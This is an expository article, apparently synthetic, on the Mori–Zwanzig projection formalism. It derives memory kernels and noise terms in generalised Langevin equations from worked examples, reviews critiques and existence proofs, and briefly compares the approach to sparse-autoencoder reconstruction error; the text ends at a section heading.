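# Mori–Zwanzig projection: the memory and noise that coarse-graining leaves behind

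## What is lost when a few variables stand for many

The Mori–Zwanzig formalism is a method of statistical physics for describing a large system by a handful of its variables. The physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig developed it in the 1960s to explain how orderly large-scale behaviour, such as diffusion or friction, arises from the motion of very many particles. Chemists, fluid modellers and applied mathematicians now use it as well, usually where the full equations are known but contain too many variables to follow. Its central result is an exact equation of motion for the variables one chooses to keep. The omitted variables still affect this equation through two terms, one that depends on the past of the kept variables and one that depends on the initial state of the omitted part of the system.

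The state of a system is the complete list of numbers that determines what happens next. For N particles, the list has 6N entries, three coordinates and three momenta for each particle (Fatkullin 2025, *The Mori-Zwanzig method of projection operators*). A reduced description keeps a few quantities computed from this list, called the resolved variables, and the rest of the state makes up the discarded variables. The full state has the Markov property, meaning that its present value determines its next value and knowledge of the past adds nothing. A reduced description usually lacks this property, as an example with two variables can show.

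### Eliminating one variable out of two

Let the whole state consist of two numbers, a and b, which change in steps according to two rules:

a(n+1) = a(n) + 0.5 b(n)

b(n+1) = 0.2 a(n) + 0.6 b(n)

Starting from a(0) = 1 and b(0) = 0.5, the rules give these values:

| Step | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1.775 | 0.63 |

If only a is of interest or can be measured, then a is the resolved variable and b the discarded one. The present value of a alone does not determine the next one. When a = 1.5, the next a is 1.775 if b = 0.55, but 1.5 if b = 0. An observer who sees only a would see identical situations lead to different outcomes.

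The way out is to express b through things the observer has seen. Applying the second rule repeatedly gives

b(1) = 0.2 a(0) + 0.6 b(0)

b(2) = 0.2 a(1) + 0.12 a(0) + 0.36 b(0)

and so on. Each further step multiplies the older contributions by 0.6 and adds 0.2 times the latest a. Putting the result into the first rule removes b at every step except the initial one:

a(n+1) = a(n) + 0.1 a(n−1) + 0.06 a(n−2) + 0.036 a(n−3) + … + 0.5 × 0.6^n × b(0)

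The sum runs back as far as a(0). Its leading piece, a(n), is the Markov term, the part of the change that depends only on the present. The pieces with older values of a form the memory term, and their weights 0.1, 0.06, 0.036 and so on are the memory kernel. The last piece is the noise term, which physicists also call the fluctuating force. It is deterministic here, but no record of a can supply it because it comes from the unseen starting value b(0).

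For the third step, the new equation gives 1.5 from the Markov term, 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.185 from the memory term, and 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.09 from the noise term. The total is 1.775, as in the table.

Each memory weight is the product of the factors along a path from a to b and back: 0.2 for passing into b, 0.6 for each step of shrinking there, and 0.5 for returning to a. Memory therefore requires a to affect b and b to affect a. If the 0.2 were zero, b would still disturb a, but only through the noise term. If the 0.5 were zero, b would have no effect on a and could be ignored.

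### The choice of projection

In this elimination, setting b to zero in the first rule leaves the Markov term. Setting b to zero is an example of a projection, an operation that replaces any quantity with its best approximation from the resolved variables. Applying the projection again changes nothing, since no b is left to remove. Fatkullin writes this property as P² = P.

Zero is the best guess for b only if b(0), taken over many possible starts, averages zero whatever the value of a(0). Suppose that it averages 0.2 × a(0) instead. The natural projection then replaces b by 0.2a, and what counts as discarded is the difference b − 0.2a. The same algebra now leads to

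a(n+1) = 1.1 a(n) + 0.05 a(n−1) + 0.025 a(n−2) + … + 0.5 × 0.5^n × [b(0) − 0.2 a(0)]

From the same start, the third step again gives 1.775, this time as 1.65 + 0.0875 + 0.0375. The motion of a is unchanged, but the Markov term accounts for more of it and the memory and noise terms for less. The size of a memory term therefore depends on the projection as well as the system, and a better guess about the discarded part can shrink it. In this example, replacing b by about 0.35a removes the memory entirely, but finding that number requires solving the full two-variable system, which a reduced description is meant to avoid.

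Larger systems follow the same pattern as long as they are linear. Wang, Benner and Heiland (2026), in *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism*, carried out the elimination for any number of variables in continuous time, with the projection that sets the discarded variables to zero. They divide the coefficients into four blocks. A11 describes how the resolved variables act on themselves, A21 how they act on the discarded ones, A22 how the discarded ones act on themselves, and A12 how these act back. The memory kernel at a time lag s is

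K(s) = A12 e^(sA22) A21

and the noise term at time t is A12 e^(tA22) x2(0), where x2(0) stands for the discarded initial state. The blocks A12, A21 and A22 correspond to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6 in the example, and the exponential takes the place of the powers of 0.6. As a check, Wang and colleagues simulated a chain of five oscillators of which they observed three, and a damped wave on a square of which they observed three quadrants. The reduced equation reproduced the full simulation in both cases, apart from small errors due to the discrete time steps.

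The weights in the two-variable example fade quickly, but the algebra does not guarantee this. Whether memory fades, and how fast, depends on the system. Wang and colleagues also treat a mass on a spring and keep only its position. With the velocity discarded, the Markov term is zero and the noise term always equals the initial velocity. Every past position has the same weight, −ω², where ω is the frequency of the oscillation. In a system with finitely many particles, according to Fatkullin, the memory also keeps recurring instead of decaying to zero. For large irreversible systems, physicists add the postulate that memory decays, which nobody has fully derived from the equations of motion.

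### Where approximation begins

These equations are all exact. But Wang and colleagues remark that the exact equation is not yet a model of the observed variables alone, since its kernel still contains the coefficients of the hidden part and its noise term still contains the hidden starting values. In the small example, computing the weights requires the rule for b, and computing the noise requires b(0). A usable model has to replace both the kernel and the noise term with something simpler, which introduces errors.

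If one cuts the history and keeps only the Markov term, a stays at 1 forever, while the true value reaches 1.775 after three steps and 2.09 after four. Also keeping the noise term and the single largest memory weight, 0.1, gives much closer values of 1.715 and 1.919 at the same steps. The shortfall still nearly triples between the third step and the fourth, because each missing contribution also lowers the values used to compute later ones.

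One can also avoid storing the past by assuming that a has always had its present value. The memory weights add up to 0.25, so the memory term becomes 0.25 a(n) and the rule becomes a(n+1) = 1.25 a(n), plus noise. Physicists call this a Markovian approximation. It predicts long-run growth of 25 per cent per step, but the true rate settles at about 17 per cent. The prediction is too high because the weights apply to earlier values of a, which were smaller. The approximation would be accurate if a hardly changed during the few steps in which the weights shrink to almost nothing.

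The other simplification concerns b(0), which a modeller may draw at random if nobody can measure it. Suppose b(0) is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. After three steps, a is either 1.775 or 0.745. The average is 1.26, which is what the Markov and memory terms give without noise. Leaving out the noise term would therefore give the right average here but an error of more than 0.5 in every run. This error is much larger than the 0.09 that the noise term contributes at the third step, because a also carries forward the effects of noise from earlier steps.

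A single random draw is still a mild approximation, because the same number multiplies every disturbance in the sequence 0.5, 0.3, 0.18 and so on, which fixes the whole sequence. Many models draw a fresh random number at every step, which is a stronger assumption and needs justification. According to *Machine learning memory kernels as closure for non-Markovian stochastic processes* (2019), a random process can replace the exact noise term only if the discarded variables move on a clearly different time scale from the resolved ones, or if the coupling between the two is weak. Under such conditions, the discarded variables act like a sum of many unrelated small pushes, and the central limit theorem applies. One hidden variable that decays by 40 per cent per step, next to a resolved variable that grows by 17 per cent, is far from that situation.

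*Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017) states that reducing a system to fewer variables necessarily introduces memory, and that the Markov term alone may misrepresent the resolved variables. This is a sound warning, but "necessarily" is slightly too strong, because memory is absent when the resolved variables do not influence the discarded ones or when the projection captures the resolved dynamics exactly. *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory* adds that averaging the equations over the unknown variables will in general give wrong results unless memory and noise terms are included.

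### From Langevin to Mori

Physicists used noise terms long before they could derive them. In 1908 Paul Langevin described the motion of a small particle suspended in a fluid with an equation containing two forces, a friction proportional to the particle's present velocity and a random force representing collisions with the molecules. The equation has no memory, and in its usual form the random force at one moment is independent of the random force at any other. Both are assumptions. *Zwanzig-Mori formalism*, a page of lecture notes from the University of Rhode Island, calls the randomness in such equations ad hoc and credits later work with deriving equations of this type from first principles.

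Nakajima (1958) took an early step in quantum theory with *On Quantum Theory of Transport Phenomena*, a paper on steady diffusion, for instance of electrons in a metal. The state of a quantum system can be written as a table of numbers, the density matrix. Its diagonal entries are the probabilities of the various basic states, and the other entries describe how these states combine. Nakajima wrote one equation for each kind of entry, then eliminated the non-diagonal part, just as b was eliminated, to get a formal solution for the probabilities alone. For weak interactions, the lowest approximation recovered a familiar memoryless equation for the probabilities. Nakajima added that a weak interaction is not enough to make this equation valid. If the impurities that scatter an electron sat at regular lattice points, the corrections would grow with the volume of the material, and the memoryless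 equation could never be a good approximation.

Zwanzig used projections to give the method a general form in 1960 and 1961. The 1961 paper derived an exact equation with memory for the probabilities of macroscopic variables, in which the response to a force may come later than the force. In the limit of slow changes, this equation reduces to Lars Onsager's older theory of irreversible processes, which has no such delay. In *Transport, Collective Motion, and Brownian Motion* (1965), Mori worked with the variables themselves instead of their probabilities and rewrote their equation of motion as a generalised Langevin equation. It has a Markov term, a memory term and a noise term, like the equation for *a* above. Deriving it for arbitrary systems, including nonlinear ones, requires operators instead of repeated substitution.

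### The same problem inside a neural network

A neural network is also a large system that people would like to describe by a few variables. It computes in layers, each of which transforms a vector of numbers and passes on the result. The activations are the vector computed at one layer for one input position, such as one word of a text. They are hard to interpret directly because a single entry may respond to several unrelated properties of the input.

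A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained dictionary that rebuilds the activations from a few active entries, called latents, out of a much longer list. In the notation of *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), it computes the latents z from the activations h and then forms the reconstruction Dz + c, where each column of D is the direction for one latent and c is a fixed offset. Researchers hope that each latent stands for something a person can recognise. The reconstruction error is the activations minus the reconstruction. A replacement model is a copy of the network in which some components are replaced by more interpretable ones that imitate their output. The imitation also leaves an error, which researchers can add back so that the copy produces the same result as the original on a given input. The copy is then exact in the same sense as the equation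 for a, with the unexplained part still included.

The two-variable example carries over fairly directly. The latents correspond to a, the reconstruction error to b, and the layers to the time steps, although each layer applies its own rule. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) examines how much of the error is simple linear structure that the dictionary has failed to learn, and how much is nonlinear. On the Mori–Zwanzig view, one would also want to know whether the error changes the latents of later layers, which is the role of the factor 0.5, and whether it contains traces of earlier latents, which is the role of the factor 0.2. Shi and colleagues report evidence that the error has predictable structure and can affect a network's behaviour, so one cannot assume that it is harmless noise.

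## The exact equation for the chosen variables

Repeated substitution reliably removes a hidden variable only when the rules are linear. If the rule for a contained b² or ab, and the rule for b were also nonlinear, there would in general be no formula for b to substitute. Mori and Zwanzig instead followed functions of the state, which evolve linearly even when the state does not.

### Functions in place of states

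Let x be the full state of a system, with dx/dt = R(x). An observable is any function u(x) of the state, such as the position of one particle or the total energy. In *Non-Markovian Optimal Prediction*, Chorin, Hald and Kupferman use an evolution operator, e^(tL), to describe how u changes over time. Applying this operator to u gives the value of u at time t if the system starts at x. The operator L, called the Liouvillian, gives the rate of change of u. By the chain rule, Lu is the sum of each component of R times the matching partial derivative of u. L is linear even when R is nonlinear, because the rate of change of u + v is the rate for u plus the rate for v.

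A mass on a spring with position q and momentum p obeys dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q in suitable units, so Lq = p, Lp = −q and L(q²) = 2qp. The evolution operator turns q into q cos t + p sin t, which is the position at time t in terms of the initial position and momentum. Both operators are linear, but they act on functions of the state, which form an infinite-dimensional space even for a system with two variables.

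Suppose that the initial states follow some probability distribution, and write ⟨u⟩ for the average of u over it. The projection P maps u to its best approximation, which is the function with the smallest mean squared error among those the modeller allows. The remainder is Qu, where Q = 1 − P, and it has zero correlation with every allowed function.

### The derivation

Let z be the resolved variable, with z(t) = e^(tL)z. Its rate of change is

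dz(t)/dt = e^(tL) Lz

Since P + Q = 1, one can split Lz into two parts:

dz(t)/dt = e^(tL) PLz + e^(tL) QLz

The first part is the Markov term, because PLz is a function of the resolved variable alone and e^(tL) evaluates it at time t. The second part is not yet the noise term, because QLz is initially uncorrelated with z but becomes correlated with it as the discarded variables respond to z.

To separate this acquired part, one introduces the orthogonal dynamics e^(tQL). It follows the same law of motion as the real system, except that Q removes at every moment whatever P would keep. A function that starts in the discarded part therefore stays there. The Dyson–Duhamel identity connects this artificial evolution to the real one. To prove it, take the product e^((t−s)L) e^(sQL) and differentiate with respect to s:

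−e^((t−s)L) L e^(sQL) + e^((t−s)L) QL e^(sQL) = −e^((t−s)L) PL e^(sQL)

The right-hand side follows from L − QL = PL. The product equals e^(tL) at s = 0 and e^(tQL) at s = t, so integrating between these limits and rearranging gives

e^(tL) = e^(tQL) + ∫₀ᵗ e^((t−s)L) PL e^(sQL) ds

Applying both sides to QLz, and writing η(t) for e^(tQL)QLz, turns the equation of motion into

dz(t)/dt = e^(tL) PLz + ∫₀ᵗ e^((t−s)L) PLη(s) ds + η(t)

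This is the generalised Langevin equation, with a Markov term, a memory term and a noise term. In the memory term, PLη(s) is the part of the noise that feeds back into the resolved description after a time s. It is a function of z alone, and the operator in front evaluates it at time t − s. It therefore determines how much the value of z from a time s ago affects how z changes now.

### Mori's projection and the sign of the kernel

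Mori allowed only multiples of z as approximations. For variables that average zero, his projection is a regression line through the origin:

Pu = (⟨uz⟩ / ⟨z²⟩) z

With this choice the equation becomes linear in z:

dz(t)/dt = ω z(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(s) z(t−s) ds + η(t)

Here ω = ⟨(Lz)z⟩ / ⟨z²⟩, and the memory kernel is K(s) = ⟨(Lη(s))z⟩ / ⟨z²⟩. With more than one resolved variable, ω and K are matrices.

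The sign before the memory integral is a convention. This reference uses a plus sign throughout, as in the two-variable example. Fatkullin and many works on friction use a minus sign and a kernel of the opposite sign. Where a positive friction kernel is more natural, it appears below as Γ(s) = −K(s).

The kernel has a further property if the system is in equilibrium, or more generally if the distribution of states stays the same over time. The average ⟨u(t)v(t)⟩ is then constant, and differentiating it gives ⟨(Lu)v⟩ = −⟨u(Lv)⟩. For a single real variable, this makes ω zero. It also turns the kernel into −⟨η(s)Lz⟩ / ⟨z²⟩. Now Lz consists of PLz, which has no correlation with η(s), and QLz, which is η(0). Therefore

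K(s) = −⟨η(s)η(0)⟩ / ⟨z²⟩

Physicists call this relation the second fluctuation–dissipation theorem. If z is the velocity of a particle, the theorem relates friction to the random pushes from the surroundings, because the same collisions cause both.

For the mass on a spring, let q be the resolved variable, and let q and p be independent with variance 1. Then PLq = Pp = 0, so the Markov term vanishes. The noise starts at QLq = p and stays equal to p because QLp = Q(−q) = 0. The kernel is −⟨p²⟩ / ⟨q²⟩ = −1 at every lag, which is the same non-decaying memory that Wang and colleagues obtained by eliminating the velocity directly.

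Such calculations are rarely possible for larger systems. According to *A Priori Estimation Of Memory Effects In Coarse-Grained Nonlinear Systems* (2016), evaluating the kernel of a nonlinear system requires solving the orthogonal dynamics, a partial differential equation in all the variables of the full state. Treating the noise as a new resolved variable gives an equation for it, but that equation contains a second kernel, whose equation contains a third, and so on. Fatkullin explains that physicists can truncate this chain in a controlled way only when some quantity is small, such as the density of a dilute gas. Otherwise they guess a form for the kernel and compare the results with experiment.

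Chorin and colleagues replace the orthogonal dynamics with the real dynamics when they compute the kernel. For the spring, this gives −cos s instead of −1, which is accurate at short lags but falls to zero at s = π/2. The approximation works when the correlations that make up the kernel die out before the two evolutions differ much.

### Zwanzig's projection and the free-energy force

Zwanzig's projection allows any function of the resolved variables, including nonlinear ones. The best approximation of u is then its conditional expectation, the average of u over all states with the same resolved values. This average keeps more information than a regression line does.

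Chorin and colleagues give an example with two coupled oscillators at positions q and r. The force on the first is −q − qr², and only its own position and momentum are resolved. At temperature 1, the average of r² for a given q is 1/(1 + q²), because the coupling holds the second oscillator more tightly when the first is far from its centre. Zwanzig's projection therefore gives the force

−q − q/(1 + q²)

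Mori's projection gives the best straight line through the same data, which is about −1.40q. At q = 0.5 the average force is −0.90 and Mori's line gives −0.70. At q = 2 the average force is −2.40 and Mori's line gives −2.80. Mori's equation is still exact, but its memory and noise terms must include the difference.

Zwanzig's force is the negative slope of a free energy, which chemists call the potential of mean force. This free energy is the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the first oscillator at q, multiplied by the temperature. The probability is proportional to exp(−q²/2) / √(1 + q²), so the free energy is q²/2 + ½ ln(1 + q²) and the average force is −q − q/(1 + q²). The Markov term therefore pushes the system towards more probable positions, and down either side of any barrier between them. A linear force cannot represent two valleys separated by a barrier.

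Zwanzig's projection can give a nonlinear force, but its memory term may depend on the past position in a complicated way, while Mori's needs only one number for each lag. Many modellers want a free-energy force together with a simple kernel. Héry, Tepper and Netz (2026), in *Comparison of different exact generalized Langevin equations*, obtain both by using two projections. An extension of Zwanzig's projection splits the acceleration into an average force and a remainder. They then use Mori's projection in the Dyson–Duhamel identity, which gives a kernel that depends only on the lag. The resulting equation is also exact.

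However, the combination generally breaks the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. The proof above required the same projection to define the noise and the kernel, since only then is Lz the sum of η(0) and something uncorrelated with η(s). With two projections, the second term is a nonlinear average force. Mori's projection makes the noise uncorrelated with the position and the velocity, but not necessarily with a nonlinear function of the position. The kernel then contains the correlation between the noise and the average force, in addition to the noise's correlation with itself.

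Jung and Jung (2026), in *Limits of the Non-Linear Generalized Langevin Equation*, measured the effect in simulations of a particle coupled to a second one that represents its surroundings. When both the external force and the coupling were nonlinear, the noise correlation no longer matched the kernel, and the gap equalled the measured correlation between force and noise. The match returned when either the force or the coupling was linear, so a nonlinear force alone does not break the theorem. Héry and colleagues trace the failure to the noise, and show that the relation holds in their equations with a simple kernel if the noise averages to zero at every value of the observable. Mori's projection gives the theorem without such a condition, but only for its own linear equation.

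### Recovering a kernel from data

Modellers usually avoid the orthogonal dynamics and infer the kernel from measurements. Let C(t) = ⟨z(t)z(0)⟩ be the autocorrelation function of the resolved variable. Multiplying Mori's equation by z(0) and averaging removes the noise term, because the noise has no correlation with z(0). In equilibrium this leaves

dC(t)/dt = ∫₀ᵗ K(s) C(t−s) ds

Differentiating once more and rearranging gives

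K(t) C(0) = C″(t) − ∫₀ᵗ K(s) C′(t−s) ds

where primes denote derivatives. This is a Volterra equation of the second kind, in which the unknown function appears both on its own and inside an integral over earlier times. One can solve it step by step, starting with K(0) = C″(0)/C(0) and using each value to find the next.

Take as a test the damped oscillation that obeys C″ + C′ + C = 0, with C(0) = 1 and C′(0) = 0. Its exact kernel is −e^(−s). With steps of 0.5 and the trapezoidal rule for the integral, the procedure gives these values:

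| Lag | C | C′ | C″ | Recovered K | Exact K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.896 | −0.377 | −0.518 | −0.613 | −0.607 |
| 1 | 0.660 | −0.534 | −0.126 | −0.375 | −0.368 |

The agreement is good even with such coarse steps, but the derivatives here are exact. With real data, an error of 0.01 in one value of C changes an estimate of C″ from three neighbouring points by 0.08 when the points are 0.5 apart. When they are 0.1 apart, the change is 2, which is larger than the kernel. Finer sampling therefore makes this naive method worse unless the measurements also become more precise.

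Jung and Jung avoid differentiating C twice by using correlations between velocities and forces, which a simulation records directly. *Reaction-Coordinate-Dependent Non-Markovian Friction Governs Protein-Folding Dynamics* (2026) describes a related method that solves for the running integral of the kernel. Both methods also handle nonlinear forces, which add a correlation between the force and the initial velocity to the Volterra equation.

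### The objections of Widder and Schilling

In Mori's equation, the autocorrelation function C determines the kernel, which in turn determines C up to its overall scale, C(0). The kernel therefore contains no information beyond the data. Widder and Schilling (2026) add in *Generalised Langevin Dynamics* that C is usually easier to analyse than the kernel and less sensitive to numerical error. Their point is part of a broader critique of how physicists interpret the equation.

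Their central argument is a derivation of Mori's equation without any projection. Take an arbitrary continuous function g, and define f as whatever is left of the motion after subtracting a memory term with g as its kernel:

f(t) = dz(t)/dt − ∫₀ᵗ g(s) z(t−s) ds

So far the equation only defines f, so it holds for every g. We now require g and f to obey the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, g(t) = −⟨f(t)f(0)⟩ / ⟨z²⟩. Substituting the definition of f gives a Volterra equation for g that otherwise involves only correlations of z and its rate of change. This equation has exactly one continuous solution. A short calculation then shows that f is uncorrelated with the initial z and that its own correlations depend only on the time difference. Therefore, g and f are Mori's kernel and noise.

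The argument holds for any system whose observables evolve continuously and whose statistics stay the same over time. Widder and Schilling conclude that Mori's equation "does not reveal any non-trivial structure of the dynamics", and that the fluctuation–dissipation theorem is really the definition of the kernel. Fitting Mori's equation to a set of equilibrium data is therefore not evidence for any particular mechanism, because the equation can be fitted to any such data. The Volterra argument does not give the formula for the noise in terms of the orthogonal dynamics, and calculating a kernel from the microscopic laws, instead of extracting it from data, still requires that formula or an approximation to it.

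Another objection is that simulating Mori's equation can be unnecessary. Modellers usually replace the exact noise term with Gaussian random numbers that have the correlations required by the theorem. If the initial z is Gaussian too, every simulated trajectory is a draw from a Gaussian distribution, because Mori's equation is linear and sums of jointly Gaussian variables are Gaussian. The mean and autocorrelation function completely determine this distribution, and the modeller already used both to build the model. One could therefore draw the whole trajectory directly from the distribution, with less numerical error.

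Such a model can differ greatly from the real system. For example, suppose a molecule switches between two shapes, with z close to 1 in one and close to −1 in the other. In a Gaussian model with the same variance and autocorrelation function, z spends about 38 per cent of its time between −0.5 and 0.5, where the molecule almost never is. Widder and Schilling also reject the common claim that the central limit theorem by itself justifies Gaussian noise. The step from deterministic to random motion is an additional assumption, and it is often unclear whether the noise varies faster than the resolved variable.

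The last objection is to the word "memory". Textbooks say that a projection separates slow variables from fast ones, but seldom define "slow". Widder and Schilling propose calling an observable slow if its rate of change is at most a fixed frequency times its own size, and if corresponding limits hold for all its higher derivatives. Without the limits on higher derivatives, the sum of two slow observables might not be slow, and no projection onto them would exist. The slow observables form a subspace that the dynamics never leaves, and so do the observables orthogonal to them. The two parts therefore evolve independently, and the memory term is zero if one projects onto the slow subspace.

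When two identical pendulums joined by a weak spring make small swings, the sum of their displacements, together with its velocity, obeys a closed equation without memory. In the same system, the displacement and velocity of the left pendulum alone do not obey such an equation, because the left pendulum affects the right one, which then acts back on it. In general, as Widder and Schilling put it, the memory term is a "coupling term" that appears when the discarded part does not evolve on its own.

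So the length of a kernel depends on more than the system, as the two-variable example showed. The objection is weaker when the variable is chosen for other reasons. An experimenter who can track only the left pendulum needs the coupling term, and its duration determines how much of the record matters for prediction. Widder and Schilling concede that their definition of slowness may not be the most suitable.

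### What the equation is good for

The Gaussian argument applies to a linear equation with Gaussian noise. Most current applications to molecules use a nonlinear free-energy force, so the trajectories need not be Gaussian. Héry and colleagues applied their equations to existing simulations of villin, a small fast-folding protein, using the fraction of correct contacts as the observable. Their equations reproduced how the spread of velocities differs between the folded and unfolded states, while a version with a constant effective mass did not. But the free energy and the effective mass came from the same simulations, so this agreement shows that the reduced model is consistent with its inputs, not that it can predict something new.

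Jung and Jung found that nonlinear models also fail when energy barriers are higher than the typical thermal energy. They extracted the exact noise from a full simulation and fed it into the reduced equation. With weak nonlinearity, the reduced trajectory converged to the original even from a different starting point. With high barriers, it drifted away even from the same starting point, and the model no longer reproduced the correct distribution of positions. Repeatedly adjusting the kernel until the autocorrelation function matched also worked for weak nonlinearity and failed for high barriers. This limitation is serious because many users want to model the crossing of high barriers.

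The best answer to the charge that the method returns only its inputs comes from a different projection. Jung (2026), in *Coarse-graining far-from-equilibrium dynamics using oblique projectors*, considers systems that constantly consume energy, such as swimming bacteria. His simplest example has two variables, with random pushes W acting on the second:

dv₀/dt = −2v₀ + v₁

dv₁/dt = −v₁ + v₀ + W

Suppose only v₀ is resolved. In the steady state the two variables are correlated, and the best linear estimate of v₁ is 2v₀. Mori's projection uses this estimate, so its Markov term is −2v₀ + 2v₀ = 0 and its kernel is −e^(−3s). Jung's projection is instead based on how a quantity responds when v₀ changes and v₁ stays fixed. It removes v₁ entirely, which leaves a Markov term of −2v₀ and a kernel of e^(−s), the same result as direct elimination.

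Both equations reproduce the autocorrelation function of v₀, but they give different results when the system is disturbed. If a constant force F acts on v₀, the average of v₀ in the full equations settles at F. Adding F to Jung's equation gives the same average, but adding it to Mori's gives 3F. Mori's noise term contains a systematic reaction to v₀, which a modeller loses by replacing the term with independent random numbers.

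Jung found the same contrast in simulations of a passive particle among self-propelled particles that move in circles. Both reduced models matched the particle's undisturbed velocity correlations well. When he confined the particle with a spring-like force, it circled much faster in the full simulation, as the new version predicted, whereas Mori's version predicted slightly slower circling. Mori's version also greatly overestimated the particle's sideways drift under a steady force. The result supports Widder and Schilling on one point, since a matching autocorrelation function did not show which model was right. But it also shows that a reduced equation can predict behaviour outside the data used to build it, if the modeller measures responses as well as correlations.

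Some uses of the equation do not depend on new physical insight. Chorin and colleagues computed a kernel once by averaging many equilibrium runs of the full system, which took about as much computation as solving the original problem directly. They could then follow the resolved variables from any other starting values with negligible computation. *Physics-informed traditional and generative Mori-Zwanzig-reduced models for multiscale systems* (2026) also seeks a model that can handle a range of initial conditions. Its memory term is a sum of chosen functions of the resolved variables, each with its own kernel, and the fluctuation–dissipation theorem provides a way to calculate these kernels. Models of this kind lie between Mori's linear functions and Zwanzig's unrestricted ones. Whether a modeller can drop the memory term depends on the separation of time scales, the subject of the next section.

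### Does the orthogonal dynamics exist?

The derivation above treated e^(tQL) as if it were an ordinary exponential. For a system with infinitely many independent observables, one has to prove that the orthogonal dynamics exists and has only one solution for each starting function. Physicists rarely proved this. Widder, Zimmer and Schilling (2025), in *On the generalized Langevin equation and the Mori projection operator technique*, quote an earlier remark that the validity of the orthogonal dynamics "has always been taken for granted".

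Mori's projection gives a well-posed orthogonal dynamics. The generator of this dynamics differs from that of the real dynamics by the operator PL, which is bounded because in equilibrium |PLu| is at most |Lz|/|z| times |u|, where |u| is the root mean square of u. By a standard theorem, subtracting a bounded operator from the generator of a well-posed evolution gives the generator of another well-posed evolution. The Dyson–Duhamel identity then holds too. The same reasoning covers any projection onto finitely many functions if they are smooth enough for L to act on them. Widder and colleagues also used Volterra methods to prove Mori's equation for systems under time-dependent driving, although they could not define the noise there through a well-posed orthogonal dynamics.

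Zwanzig's projection keeps infinitely many functions, and PL is then usually unbounded. Widder and Schilling demonstrate this with the mass on a spring, keeping all functions of q. The functions exp(nq − n²) all have size 1, but they become steeper as n grows, and applying L to them gives functions of size n. L is therefore unbounded, and so is PL. The equation for q is unaffected, because QLq = p and QLp = 0 as before. But no one has yet proved that the orthogonal dynamics works for general observables and systems. Until someone does, Widder and Schilling argue, the Dyson–Duhamel identity is only an equation that the orthogonal dynamics would have to satisfy, and we can't assume that it has a unique solution.

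Dror Givon, Raz Kupferman and Ole Hald made the first progress in 2005. For projections onto finitely many functions, they proved that a unique solution exists by reducing the problem to Volterra equations. For Zwanzig's projection, they proved that weak solutions exist in Hamiltonian systems, which conserve energy as in classical mechanics, when the distribution of states does not change over time. A weak solution need not be smooth enough to satisfy the equation at each moment, but it satisfies an integrated version, obtained by multiplying the equation by smooth test functions and moving the derivatives onto them.

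Widder's *Mori-Zwanzig formalism* (2026) extends the existence proof to a large class of systems that lose energy or whose distribution changes over time. The main condition is that the size of an observable grows no faster than a fixed exponential. An oscillator with friction satisfies this condition, and Widder works through that case for initial states confined to a disc. The proof does not show that the weak solution is unique. There can be at most one sufficiently smooth solution, but it is unknown whether one exists. It is also unknown whether a weak solution is regular enough to satisfy the Dyson–Duhamel identity, which the derivation of the generalised Langevin equation requires.

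Zwanzig's equation, the one with the free-energy force, therefore still lacks a rigorous foundation in general. This matters less for computation than for theory, because a computer model can use only finitely many functions of the resolved variables, and the theorem for finite projections covers these if they are smooth enough. In a neural network, a finite number of layers replaces continuous time, so the integral becomes a finite sum and the corresponding identity follows from algebra alone.

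## A particle in a bath and in a liquid: when memory can be dropped

For most systems, nobody can solve the orthogonal dynamics. A particle coupled to many harmonic oscillators is an exception, because ordinary algebra gives its memory kernel and noise term exactly. Physicists call the oscillators a bath because they surround the particle and exchange energy with it. George Ford, Mark Kac and Peter Mazur used such a model in 1965 to study Brownian motion, the irregular movement of a small particle in a fluid. Zwanzig's *Nonlinear generalized Langevin equations* (1973) extended the method to a particle under an arbitrary nonlinear force.

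### Solving for the oscillators

Let the particle have mass 1, position x and velocity v, and let U(x) be the potential of any outside force. Oscillator j also has mass 1. Its position is qⱼ, its momentum pⱼ and its frequency ωⱼ, and the constant cⱼ measures how strongly it is coupled to the particle. In Zwanzig's model, each oscillator contributes the energy

½ pⱼ² + ½ ωⱼ² (qⱼ − cⱼx/ωⱼ²)²

It therefore swings about a centre, cⱼx/ωⱼ², that shifts when the particle moves. The equations of motion are

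dv/dt = −U′(x) + Σ cⱼ (qⱼ − cⱼx/ωⱼ²)

d²qⱼ/dt² = −ωⱼ² qⱼ + cⱼx

The second equation is linear in qⱼ, however complicated U may be. If one treats x(t) as known for the moment, its solution is that of an oscillator under an external push:

qⱼ(t) = qⱼ(0) cos ωⱼt + pⱼ(0) sin(ωⱼt)/ωⱼ + (cⱼ/ωⱼ) ∫₀ᵗ sin(ωⱼs) x(t−s) ds

Integrating by parts turns the past positions into past velocities. It also produces a term cⱼx(t)/ωⱼ², which cancels the same term in the force on the particle. Substituting the result into the first equation leaves

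dv/dt = −U′(x) − ∫₀ᵗ Γ(s) v(t−s) ds + η(t)

with the friction kernel

Γ(s) = Σ (cⱼ²/ωⱼ²) cos ωⱼs

and the noise term

η(t) = Σ cⱼ { [qⱼ(0) − cⱼx(0)/ωⱼ²] cos ωⱼt + pⱼ(0) sin(ωⱼt)/ωⱼ }

The noise term is exactly the force that the oscillators would exert if the particle were held at x(0), which gives the orthogonal dynamics a physical meaning. Fatkullin notes that in a system made only of oscillators, the orthogonal dynamics is ordinary mechanical motion without the kinetic energy of the resolved part, so the resolved part stands still. The memory term is the extra force that arises because the particle moved and shifted the centres of the oscillators.

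The kernel depends only on frequencies and coupling constants, but the noise also depends on the bath's initial state. Zwanzig assumes that the bath starts in thermal equilibrium around a particle held at x(0). The noise then averages to zero and satisfies the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, even when a nonlinear external force acts on the particle. If the bath instead reached equilibrium before the particle was coupled to it, every qⱼ(0) averages to zero and the noise has an average of −x(0)Γ(t), a systematic push that lasts as long as the kernel does.

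The simple form of the kernel requires linear coupling. *Ergodic properties of quasi-Markovian generalized Langevin equations with configuration dependent noise* (2018) describes a version in which the coupling force is linear in the oscillators' positions but nonlinear in the particle's. One can still solve for the bath, but the kernel and the noise depend on the particle's position.

### How a spread of frequencies makes the kernel decay

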